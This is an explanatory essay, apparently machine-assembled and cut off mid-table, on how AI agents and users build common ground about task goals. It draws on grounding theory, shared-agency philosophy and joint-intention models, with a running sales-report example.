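# How AI agents and the people they assist establish common ground about goals

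## Common ground and how people establish it in conversation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, or moving in the world as a robot does. People mostly give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Suppose a user asks an agent in early August for "the quarterly sales report". The user's company starts its fiscal year in February, so its latest full fiscal quarter ran from May through July, while the latest full calendar quarter ran from April through June. The request could refer to either one. Because the two quarters share two months, the user might well miss the mistake if the agent reported on the wrong one.

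Two colleagues in the same sales office would rarely misunderstand each other about the word "quarter", because both know it means the fiscal quarter there and each assumes the other knows it. Philosophers and psychologists call such information common ground. It consists of what two parties both take to be true and each assume the other takes to be true. They add to it together through a process called grounding, in which one party offers information and gets evidence that the other understood it. Most of the basic theory comes from studies of conversation between people, and some parts of it apply to AI agents better than others.

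### What makes information common

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with two emails. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same news separately. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does, so Fred can't mention "tomorrow's visit" to Barney and expect him to follow. If Betty had sent one message to both of them, he could. The same can easily happen between an agent and a user. The agent may have read in a finance database that the fiscal year starts in February, which the user knows by heart, but the user can't count on the agent knowing it until something shows that it does.

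The idea took shape over about two decades. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two people could meet in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place and couldn't communicate. Each has to go where the other will expect to find him, which depends on what each expects the other to expect. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis drew on such puzzles to develop an account of common knowledge, which rests on a "basis", such as an agreement the two have openly made. In 1972 Stephen Schiffer spelled out what mutual knowledge of a fact *p* involves: A knows *p*, B knows *p*, A knows that B knows *p*, B knows that A knows *p*, and so on without end.

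Robert Stalnaker brought the idea of common ground into the study of conversation in 1978. In his account, a speaker takes certain things for granted as common ground, and an assertion adds its content to them unless somebody rejects it. Stalnaker (2002) believes the name comes from lectures by Paul Grice. He later widened the requirement for common ground from belief to acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation. This suits work with an agent well, because a user can say "assume fiscal quarters for now" and the two can proceed whether or not either believes it is the final answer.

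It is hard to say where one could safely cut off Schiffer's endless list. Clark and Marshall show why in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, with a story about a Marx Brothers festival. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. Ann then sees a late edition that corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If Bob hasn't seen it, he will think of the wrong film when she asks whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". So Ann needs to know that Bob knows about the correction.

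Suppose Bob has seen the corrected listing in the late edition, and Ann can tell because he has circled it in red pen. But Bob doesn't know that Ann has seen the late edition too. He will assume she still believes the old listing, so he will again pick the wrong film. Now Ann needs to know that Bob knows that *she* knows. Clark and Marshall extend the example with a blue pencil and then a mirror, and they show how to add a further twist that defeats any finite list of such conditions. If Ann had to check every level, she would never finish, yet people produce phrases like "the movie tonight" in a second or two.

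One way to avoid an endless list of beliefs about beliefs is to stop after a few levels. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, for example, define mutual belief with three. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check even a short list. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon in which one person thinks about what a second person is thinking about the first, and fewer than a third could manage one more level. Yet children of six to eight often use phrases like "the dog" correctly. The lists also grow quickly. Herbert Clark's 2025 entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people at four levels, and 340 for four people.

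Clark and Marshall's preferred way out goes back to Lewis's basis. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them. Each sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. From this one scene Ann could work out that Bob knows about the candle, that he knows she knows, and as many further steps as she liked. Because she could, she doesn't have to. In general, A and B mutually know *p* if there is some state of affairs G such that:

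1. A and B both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both of them that *p*.

An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that arguments for the endless list show only that two people would be *entitled* to each further belief, not that they hold it. A shared basis also meets this objection, because the two people then need only be entitled to those beliefs.

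In the report example, G could be a line in the chat where the user wrote "our fiscal year starts in February". Both parties have access to the line, and each can tell that the other does. Clark and Marshall call this linguistic copresence. They consider it somewhat weaker evidence than seeing a candle together, because the parties must also assume that the hearer understood the words and, later, that the hearer can still recall them.

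People also draw common ground from belonging to the same community. Two people who know they are both pediatricians can take a great deal of medicine for granted without discussing it. An agent may know far more finance than the user does, but it doesn't belong to the sales office, and the user can't tell which office habits it has picked up. Clark similarly argues in his encyclopedia entry that chatbots have no biography and belong to no profession or town, so a physicist talking to one will wonder whether she can bring up leptons as she would with a fellow physicist. His evidence is mainly conceptual. A user can supply some of what is missing by giving the agent the company's documents, but still has to find out whether they were enough.

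### How something said enters common ground

In conversation, the basis for common ground comes mostly from what people say to each other. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that saying something is not enough to make it common ground. They worked from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of casual British conversations that researchers had taped in secret. In one conversation, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon". The first repeats the question, and the other says "oh" and then "only Friday and Monday". On Clark and Schaefer's account, the first man had to say the question twice to succeed in asking it, and the two could be sure he had succeeded only when the other man answered and he didn't object to the answer.

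They call such a unit a contribution and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that he believes he has understood, assuming that once A registers this evidence, A will also believe that B has understood. Acceptance here concerns only understanding, so B may understand a request and still refuse it. Whether the two also share an intention to do something together is a separate question.

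B's evidence can take five main forms, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: B keeps listening and shows no sign of trouble.
2. A relevant next contribution: B goes on to whatever should come next, for instance by answering the question.
3. Acknowledgement: B nods or says "uh huh".
4. Demonstration: B shows what he took A to mean, for instance by paraphrasing it.
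5. Display: B repeats A's words verbatim.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. The speaker and listener aim for what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, the point at which both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Gossip requires little evidence, but callers to British directory enquiries have to get a telephone number exactly right. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, these callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

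This could start another regress, because A also has to understand B's "uh huh". Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect weaker evidence at each step. In one of their recordings, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much" and moves on. Such exchanges rarely take more than two or three rounds.

When a user asks an agent for "the quarterly sales report", the request is a presentation, which the agent can accept in several ways. It can start work without replying, or reply "Sure". It can repeat "the quarterly sales report", which ranks highest on Clark and Schaefer's scale but is useless here, because the user and the agent would interpret those words differently. Or it can say that it will total sales for April through June. This is a demonstration, which ranks one level lower, but it reveals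 the misunderstanding. The ranking seems wrong for cases like this, as critics have argued, because a verbatim repetition shows that the listener heard the words, while a paraphrase shows at least some understanding.

Suppose the agent does mention April through June. The user answers that the company's quarters start in February, so the report should cover May through July. Conversation analysts call this correction a third-turn repair, and Clark and Schaefer's recordings include a similar case. One speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, is told that the surveyor does, and has to explain that he meant who decides the asking price. The agent then says "May through July" and queries the database. The user accepts the corrected version by letting the agent continue and turning to other work. If the report is for a quick look, the two have probably reached the grounding criterion. If it is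 going to the board, the user may also want to know whether the agent has subtracted returned goods.

Clark and Schaefer also distinguish four states that B may believe he is in: he did not notice that A spoke, he noticed but did not hear properly, he heard but did not understand, or he understood. Much of the repair in human conversation deals with problems of hearing. An agent that reads typed text nearly always receives the words intact, so almost all of its trouble is in understanding them, with no garbled words to signal a problem.

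### Least collaborative effort

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people in conversation try to keep down the total work they both do, from the first attempt at a phrase until both accept it. This replaced an older view that speakers should find the shortest adequate phrase before they speak. A speaker may be short of time, have something too complicated to say in one go, or not know what the hearer needs. In each case, it can take less work to offer something imperfect and let the other person help fix it. An underspecified request leaves out information needed to tell a right result from a wrong one, such as which months a sales report should cover or whether its figures should be net of returns. Such a request can therefore be a sensible way to start, provided that the other party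 does its share of the work.

Their experiment used eight pairs of Stanford students, with a screen between the two partners. Each student had the same twelve cards, showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, which took about 25 minutes total.

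Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first likened a figure to "a person who's ice skating", but with both arms stretched forward, and by the end called it "the ice skater". The share of placements that needed only one description and an "okay" rose from 18% to 84%, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

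Two findings suggest that the directors' descriptions changed partly because of the matchers, and not merely because the directors were getting used to the figures. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had earlier found that people shorten their descriptions only if the listener can talk back. Some directors also replaced their own wording with the matcher's. One described a figure as a person carrying something, the matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director used the matcher's version on the next round.

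Descriptions also got shorter within each round as the pair worked through the twelve positions, as expected when fewer cards remain to be confused with each other. But they shortened by 4.6 words per position in the first round and only 0.4 in the sixth, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way. By the sixth round, the pairs had names for the figures and no longer depended on which cards were left. The study had only sixteen undergraduates and used deliberately odd figures, but the effect is large.

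A user and an agent should be able to develop the same kind of shorthand. After a few exchanges, "the quarterly report" could come to mean one specific thing, as long as the agent still has access to what they agreed on earlier.

### What a text chat leaves out

The students could hear each other hesitate, but people typing to each other cannot. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes such differences using eight properties that a medium may have. Face-to-face talk has the first six, and email has only the last two. The paper was written long before AI agents, so the right-hand column applies its list to a case the paper does not cover.

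| Property | Meaning | Text chat with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The parties share physical surroundings | No, though a file both can open gives a little of it |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives about when its author produces it | Yes while the user watches; no once the user leaves |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Mostly no |
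| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Mostly yes, within one thread |
| Reviewability | Each can reread the other's messages | Yes |
| Revisability | Each can revise a message before sending it | Yes |

A chat with an agent starts much like the "terminal teleconference" on Clark and Brennan's list of media, and becomes more like email when the user leaves the agent to work alone.

When a medium lacks features that help conversation, people have to put in more effort to communicate. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort, which they call "costs". The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. Both have to deal with starting a conversation, delays, imprecise timing, changing speakers, pointing at or showing things, mistakes, and repairs. People use whatever technique takes the least total effort, so the same two people will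 establish common ground differently by telephone and by letter.

The effort of establishing common ground is divided unevenly between an agent and its user. An agent can write a page in seconds that takes the user minutes to read, so a long restatement of the task is far more work for the user than for the agent. Taking turns is easy while the user is watching the screen, but a question asked while the user is asleep may go unanswered for hours. Misunderstandings can also do more harm, because an agent that has misunderstood which quarter the user meant can build a whole afternoon's work on the mistake before anyone looks.

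Text chat arguably suffers most from losing the weakest kind of evidence about whether someone has understood, such as a facial expression. A human assistant who looks puzzled on hearing "the quarterly report" will get an explanation without asking for one. In a text chat, neither party can see the other's face, and silence is hard to interpret. But a chat leaves a record, so if the user wrote "fiscal" last Tuesday, both parties can go back and find it.

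### Grounding acts, and a problem for anyone building a system

Clark and Schaefer's contribution model describes finished conversations well, but Traum argues in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that a machine can't use it during a conversation, at least not directly. His example comes from a system that helps people plan freight trains. A person says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the system says "ok". Under the model, that is one contribution, with a presentation two utterances long. If the system says "ok" after Corning and again after the oranges, there are two contributions. But the two conversations are identical when the person has just said "Corning". The system has to decide what to do next, and it can't use the model to determine whether the presentation is over.

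Traum also doubts that moving on to the next step is always evidence of understanding. An answer such as "only Friday and Monday" shows that the speaker understood a question, because it would make no sense without one. A remark that would have been equally apt without the preceding utterance shows very little. An agent that goes straight to the database after the user's request falls in between. The user can tell that it understood the request was for sales figures, but not which months it thinks the user meant.

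His alternative breaks grounding into acts that a single utterance can perform. A party can initiate a new unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, or cancel the unit. After every act the system is in one of seven defined states, so it always knows what is still missing. In the report example, the user's request initiates a unit, which now needs an acknowledgement. If the agent asks "which months?", it requests a repair, and the unit now waits for the user. The user's "May through July" is the repair, the agent's "okay" acknowledges it, and the system marks the unit as grounded. Even then a later repair can reopen it. Traum treats "grounded" as a current best guess. (Researchers have since counted acts of this sort to compare language models with people.)

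Traum acknowledges that treating content as either grounded or not is an oversimplification, and that it can be hard to tell which act an utterance performs. If the agent says "April through June", it could be acknowledging the request or asking for a repair. Traum suggests that such an utterance might be an acknowledgement if it turns out to be right and a request for repair if it turns out to be wrong.

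The scheme also fits speech better than other media. In one set of spoken planning dialogues, partners gave some grounding response to over 93% of substantive turns. The figure was 41% in a mystery-solving task where people typed in a virtual world and shared a whiteboard. The tasks also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the medium, but it is what one would expect if people rely on a lasting record when they have one.

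To cover such differences, Traum proposes a rough formula for how useful it is to perform a given act in order to ground a given piece of content:

U = GC × (G₁ − G₀) / C

GC stands for how much the content needs grounding, G₀ and G₁ for how well grounded it is before and after the act, and C for the effort the act takes, including any further repairs it sets off. As an invented example, suppose the choice of quarter has a GC of 10 and the report's font has a GC of 1. If a one-line question has a C of 1 and raises groundedness from 0.5 to 1 in both cases, asking about the quarter scores 5 and asking about the font scores 0.5. The formula combines the harm of leaving something ungrounded and the effort of fixing it in one expression, but it doesn't include a way to estimate any of these quantities, and Traum presents it as an initial attempt.

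### How often people repair understanding

Clarification is a routine part of ordinary conversation. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from 8 families, including Mandarin, Siwu, Icelandic and Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases in which one person signaled a communication problem and the other fixed it, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

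Dingemanse and colleagues found that people used the same three types of signal to flag a problem with what someone had said in every language they studied. "Huh?" doesn't specify the problem, "Who?" identifies the part that caused it, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the other person to confirm. The guess takes the most effort to produce, averaging 13 characters against 3.7 for "huh?" and similar signals, but leaves the other person the least to do. People use the most specific signal they can manage, even though "huh?" would take them less effort. They use "huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping talk or some other activity has interfered, and they tend to become more specific if a first attempt fails. On average, the signal and the fix together are no longer than the utterance they repair.

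An agent unsure which quarter the user means could ask "Could you clarify?", "Which quarter?" or "May through July?". Going by people's habits, the last is preferable when the agent has a decent guess. The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes shouldn't serve as a target, though, because it comes from family and friends chatting, often over food, and partly reflects trouble with hearing that an agent doesn't have. It also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

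### Do speakers really keep track of common ground?

Everything so far assumes that people pay attention to what their partner knows, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) held that speakers choose their wording based on the common ground so far. The psychologists Boaz Keysar and William Horton disputed this. In an experiment published in 1996, speakers described shapes on a screen to a listener. A second shape, which made a phrase like "the small circle" helpful, was sometimes visible to both people and sometimes only to the speaker. Speakers with time to spare took this difference into account, but those in a hurry referred to the second shape just as often when the listener couldn't see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own point of view and then, if time allows, correct for the other person's. Keysar and other colleagues later found that listeners,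 similarly, would look at, and sometimes reach for, an object that the speaker could not have known about.

In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), Keysar also points out that a speaker who uses information both parties have may be using it only because *she* has it. To demonstrate an effect of common ground, an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether the two have it in common. That is a fair requirement, and much of the earlier evidence doesn't meet it. The tangram study meets it in part, since directors adopted matchers' wording, but no director in it was given a new partner who hadn't heard the old names.

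The reply came from experiments that did vary what the two parties shared. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell reported in 2003 that listeners favoured objects in common ground from the earliest moments their eye movements could show it, although objects that only they could see still distracted them somewhat. Susan Brennan and Hanna argued in 2009 that people adapt to a partner immediately when the relevant fact is simple and already at hand, such as whether the partner can see an object, and more slowly when they would have to work it out. *Multiple Perspectives Theory* notes that Clark and Marshall proposed shortcuts based on shared experience, and never supposed that people ran through the endless list of who knows what.

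Both camps accept that people sometimes take a partner's knowledge into account and sometimes fail to, and they disagree mostly about how early this happens and how much effort it takes. On either account, the user who wants a sales report would have trouble doing it. The user can't easily see what the agent knows about the company's calendar, and somebody who has worked in fiscal quarters for ten years may not notice that "quarter" has another meaning. A chat window gives the user time to revise the request before sending it, but the user has to suspect a problem first.

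## What partners in a joint task must share about its goal

Once the user has told the agent that the quarter runs from May through July, the two agree on what the request means, but they may still not agree on what the report needs to accomplish. Suppose the board wants the report to decide whether to close the company's northern office. An agent that produces one correct total for the whole company has understood "quarterly", but the board can't use that total to make its decision.

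A goal in this fuller sense has at least five parts, and a request can leave any of them open.

| Part of the goal | What the user may have in mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The board has to decide about the northern office |
| Test of success | The report gives sales by region, net of returns, and agrees with the company's accounts |
| Limits | The agent has until Thursday, changes no records and sends the report to nobody but the user |
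| Means | The figures come from the finance database, not from the sales team's spreadsheets |
| Who may decide what | The agent picks the charts, and the user decides what to do about missing data |

Partners need to share some of these more fully than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that legislators from rival parties can pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. Likewise, the agent doesn't have to care about the northern office, but knowing about the decision helps a good deal, because the agent could then work out that the report needs regional figures. The means can mostly stay private, unless a heavy database query would slow down the user's colleagues. A mistake about the test of success or the limits can make the report worthless or cause irreversible damage. If the two haven't settled who may decide what, the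 agent can't tell which remaining gaps it may fill alone.

### Plans that mesh

Philosophers came to these questions by asking what makes an activity joint in the first place. Two strangers on a crowded sidewalk keep adjusting to each other so as not to collide, but they aren't taking a walk together. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed an account of what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three defining features, which would look like this in the report example:

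- Mutual responsiveness: each party adjusts to what the other does and intends. If the user mentions that the board now meets on Tuesday, the agent skips the slower parts of its analysis. If the agent says that July figures for one region are late, the user warns the board to expect an estimate.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that the two of them get the report done, and not merely that it does its own share. An agent with this commitment wouldn't stop at a failed query and call its part finished.
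- Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other. The user arranges access to the database, and the agent mentions that a slide the user is preparing has last year's total on it. Bratman settles for a weak version, in which each would help in at least some circumstances.

Bratman also requires that the partners' subplans mesh, meaning that the partners could carry out both. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. The partners must also intend that their subplans mesh, rather than leave it to luck, since otherwise neither would try to resolve a clash.

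Suppose the user plans to put the new report next to last quarter's, which lists sales by region, while the agent is grouping sales by product. Both want a report on May through July and both plans are reasonable, but they don't mesh. How the agent words its queries, by contrast, doesn't affect anything the user plans to do. Under Bratman's condition, the agent therefore has a fairly precise set of choices to check during the work, namely those that could interfere with the user's plans.

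*A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a lecture by Bratman published in 2022, restates the account using two people who travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk. Each also intends that their subplans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All this is largely out in the open between them.

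One might doubt, as Hoffman does, that anyone can intend what another person does. Bratman replies that if two people planning a trip each know the other will carry on provided they do, each can be confident that their own intention will lead to their taking the trip together.

The lecture also stresses that plans are normally partial. Bratman can plan to visit his sister next month and leave the ride from the airport for later, because he trusts himself to settle it in time. So a request can reasonably leave details open. But when two parties share a plan, one may fill a gap without the other knowing, and Bratman's conditions don't specify when the party who filled it has to tell the other.

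### The duty to report

Computer scientists took up that problem because they wanted machines that could work in teams. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead the way and B will follow until B recognizes the road home. Both intend to do this, and each knows that the other does, but the convoy can still break up. If A turns into a side street, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even a considerate B may be afraid to pull over in case A misinterprets the stop.

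Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Parties x and y have a joint persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when three things are true:

1. They mutually believe that p has not been achieved yet.
2. They mutually believe that both want p to be achieved eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a "weak goal".

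In the 1990 definition, x has p as a weak goal if x doesn't think p is achieved and has the goal of achieving it, if x thinks p is achieved and has the goal of making that mutually believed, or if x thinks p is impossible and has the goal of making that mutually believed. Course slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone give a version with a fourth condition, in which x thinks p has become irrelevant and has the goal of letting the team know.

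The duty to communicate follows from these definitions. Let p be the goal that the user has a correct report on May through July by Thursday. Suppose the agent discovers that the finance department won't close its July books until Friday. In the theory, a party's goals are consistent with its beliefs, so the agent can no longer have p as an ordinary goal. It doesn't believe p has been achieved either. But the third condition still applies, because the user hasn't heard about the delay and so the two don't mutually believe that p is impossible. The only remaining possibility is that the agent has the goal of establishing that mutual belief, and it keeps this goal until it succeeds, normally by telling the user.

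By the same argument, an agent that finishes the report has to show it to the user, not just produce it. Levesque and colleagues think this is why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver. The argument also applies to the user, who has to tell the agent if the board cancels its meeting and the report becomes pointless. Until the user does so, the agent should keep working, even if the silence makes it suspect that nobody needs the report any more. Levesque and colleagues defend this persistence because each party can rely on the other to say when the work is futile, whereas a team would break up if its members quit at the first doubt.

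The proof assumes that the parties can always get the news to each other, which isn't true when the user is asleep and the deadline is at dawn. A bigger gap for this topic is that the definition assumes both parties have the same p in mind. If the user means May through July and the agent means April through June, they have no joint persistent goal, although each believes they do. The agent could report "done" in good faith and satisfy the user without either of them breaking the rule.

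Levesque and colleagues define a joint *intention* as partners' commitment to do something while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This definition predicts that partners will say something like "ready" at the start and an occasional "uh-huh" later to maintain that belief. *Confirmations and Joint Action* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) uses it to explain why people in an experiment confirmed things so often while working on a task. *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog* adds that people in a conversation are jointly committed to understanding one another, which would explain why they also ask clarifying questions. An agent with both commitments would have to report on its progress and check whether it and the user mean the same thing by "the quarterly report".

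Partners may not need mutual belief. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show that parties can act jointly without reaching common belief in the standard sense. They propose a weaker condition, which concerns what each party believes when it acts, and prove that it is, in a sense, both necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. This condition suits users and agents, who often work at different times.

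### Filling in a partial plan

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives the fullest account of how partners get from a vague plan to a finished one. Its main example is a dinner for which Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but they have to tell each other about possible conflicts, such as needing the same pan at the same time. For the dessert, both must know how they will make it, and each must know that the other knows. Much of the plan may be undecided at any moment. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe.

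Grosz and Kraus call such a structure a SharedPlan. To have one, a group needs:

1. mutual belief about a "recipe", meaning a way of doing the whole task by way of smaller actions, which may be incomplete
2. individual intentions that the group does the task, and that each partner succeeds at their own part
3. plans for the smaller actions, some of them individual and some shared

In 1990, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner published an earlier version of the theory, which left out the commitment to a partner's success. Levesque and colleagues counted this version among the theories that the convoy example undermines.

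A user and an agent might divide the report in a similar way. The agent collects the figures, the user writes the commentary, and the two decide together which regions to highlight. They can start work before they have chosen the regions. The agent can fill gaps in its own part without telling the user, unless a choice might conflict with the user's part. But it has to tell the user when it fills a gap in the shared part, for instance by highlighting the northern office. On this view, the agent should check with the user when an open part of the shared plan is about to become definite, which will usually happen several times during a long task. It can't ask every question at the start, because neither party can foresee all the choices yet.

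These theories mostly specify how rational partners would behave. Grosz and Kraus say they meant theirs as a guide for building agents, not as a complete description of how people collaborate. None of the theories measures how often partners make mistakes.

### How common ground fails without anyone noticing

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) draw on real teams and accidents to argue that joint activity rests on a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to take part and do the work of coordinating. Each party accepts that it may have to set aside some of its short-term goals. Each tries to detect and repair any loss of common ground that could disrupt the work, and tells the others before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing the compact because common ground erodes as the situation changes and people interpret it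 differently. Klein and colleagues consider breakdowns inevitable, whatever procedures a team adopts.

One of their cases is similar to the report example. Gary had given a presentation in Scotland, and his colleague Dave was to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation, and she did. The day before Dave left, Gary found him under pressure because he still had to put materials together. As they went through the slides, Gary asked where the exercise handouts were, but Dave had never heard of them. Gary had meant everything he used in Scotland when he said "the presentation", but Veronica thought he meant the slide file, and the handouts were in a separate text file.

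Klein and colleagues think many failures follow the same pattern. One party wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they don't ask. The first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets everything that follows accordingly. In the report example, the user might assume that the agent knows to subtract returned goods. The agent has never come across the practice, so it doesn't ask, and the user concludes that it must know.

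Veronica could have reported back what she had sent, but Klein and colleagues doubt that this works in general. She would probably have given that much detail only if she had been unsure about the text file, and then she would have asked. They think it would have been better for Gary to explain his overall aim, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. This is the best argument in the literature for telling an agent the purpose of a task. Their doubt about reporting back carries less weight for an agent, because a developer can have it list what it included every time, even when it is sure, though the user may not read the list.

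### Can a machine be a partner?

Klein and colleagues also describe a coordination failure between people and a machine. In a flight simulation by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, pilots programmed the aircraft's automation with altitude limits for their approach. Air traffic control then switched them to a parallel runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the software deleted the altitude limits, which still applied, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human copilot would have known that the change of runway didn't affect the altitudes.

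Klein and colleagues concluded from such cases that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a basic compact. Their example was a traveler who wants the least confusing route. Navigation services could find the fastest or shortest route, but the least confusing one depends on which landmarks the traveler knows. Their conclusion was fair in 2004, but a current language model can ask about the landmarks and use the answer, so this argument from ability is now much weaker. Whether a machine can be *committed* to anything is still an open question, and the answer depends on what commitment involves.

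If commitment consists in reliably playing a certain role, machines may be capable of it, and one can test an agent's commitment by checking whether it keeps at the task and reports when the task has become impossible. Levesque and colleagues wrote their definitions with robots in mind, and *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a system called STEAM in which commitments based on their theory determine what software agents communicate to each other. Bratman also allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role as the intentions he describes, and he claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, not that they are necessary.

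The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds a stricter view, that acting together creates obligations between the partners. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, a joint commitment entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not playing their role. Gilbert also holds that nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI agent to owe a user anything in this sense. Users also have good reason not to want such an arrangement, since they would need the agent's consent to cancel a report.

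Giving the user the last word raises a difficulty for Bratman's account as well. Bratman (2008) limits it to groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and leaves out an orchestra with a conductor. A user and an agent are more like the orchestra. The paper *Cooperation* argues that people with roles in an organization can cooperate without sharing an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abraham Roth suggests that one participant may revise the plan alone when circumstances change, and the others go along unless they think there has been a mistake. This seems to fit a user and an agent better than Gilbert's rule. An agent could follow Roth's suggestion as long as it tells the user when it suspects a mistake.

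Other researchers think the demanding accounts were too demanding to begin with. *Intentional joint agency* (2013) notes that young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they can reason about other minds in the way those accounts require. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) starts from a collective goal, an outcome to which the parties' actions are directed together, not just individually, and leaves open which mental states produce this joint direction. Cordula Vesper, Stephen Butterfill and colleagues had argued in 2010 that a participant must at least represent the goal, her own task and the fact that she can't reach the goal alone.

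An agent and a user could meet these minimal conditions whether or not the agent has intentions. But minimal accounts work best for tasks like carrying a table, where both people can see the table and feel which way the other is pulling. The user can't see what the agent counts as a finished report, and meeting the minimal conditions wouldn't reveal a difference between the agent's idea of one and the user's.

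The remaining alternative is to stop treating the system as a partner. The computer scientist William Clancey, whom Klein and colleagues cite, preferred to call such systems assistants because he thought real collaboration requires a personal project, not just a job. An assistant only has to infer what the user wants and provide it. Formal models called assistance games are built on a similar idea. Treating the system as an assistant fits the user's authority well and avoids the question of what obligations a machine can have.

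A user doesn't need to know how an agent interprets the details of a job if they can hand it over completely. Grosz and Kraus call this kind of delegation "contracting out". In their example, Kate can pay someone to change her car's oil and has little reason to follow how they do it. A sales report is different if the user is writing commentary around it and has to defend it before the board. An agent might correctly infer that it should subtract returns from the total, but if the user doesn't know it has done so, they may subtract them again.

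## How an agent notices that it may have misunderstood the goal

An agent that isn't sure whether to subtract returned goods can ask the user, look at last quarter's report or state its assumption. It will do none of these unless it first notices a gap in its understanding of the goal. If it doesn't, only the user can catch the mistake, usually after the work is finished.

Gaps in a request are hard to notice partly because a language model produces a guess as fluently as a fact. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) attribute models' tendency to invent values the user never gave to the way they learn to predict the next word. In an example from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the coding model Qwen 3 Coder was given a vague complaint about how a program interpreted two-digit years. It recalled published standards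 for dates, decided that the program's cutoff year was wrong and changed it, without exploring much of the code. The change happened to be correct, but the model's reasoning could have looked exactly the same if the user had wanted a different cutoff.

Other gaps in a request become visible only after work has begun. A request for "the quarterly sales report" doesn't mention returned goods, so the agent learns that it must choose whether to subtract them only when it opens the finance database and sees separate columns for gross and net sales. An agent that looks for gaps only when it first reads the request will miss this one.

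### What can be missing from a request

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which omissions made agents fail at 33 simulated office tasks and sorted the missing information into four kinds. The last column applies each kind to the sales report.

| Kind | What is unclear | Example from LHAW | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
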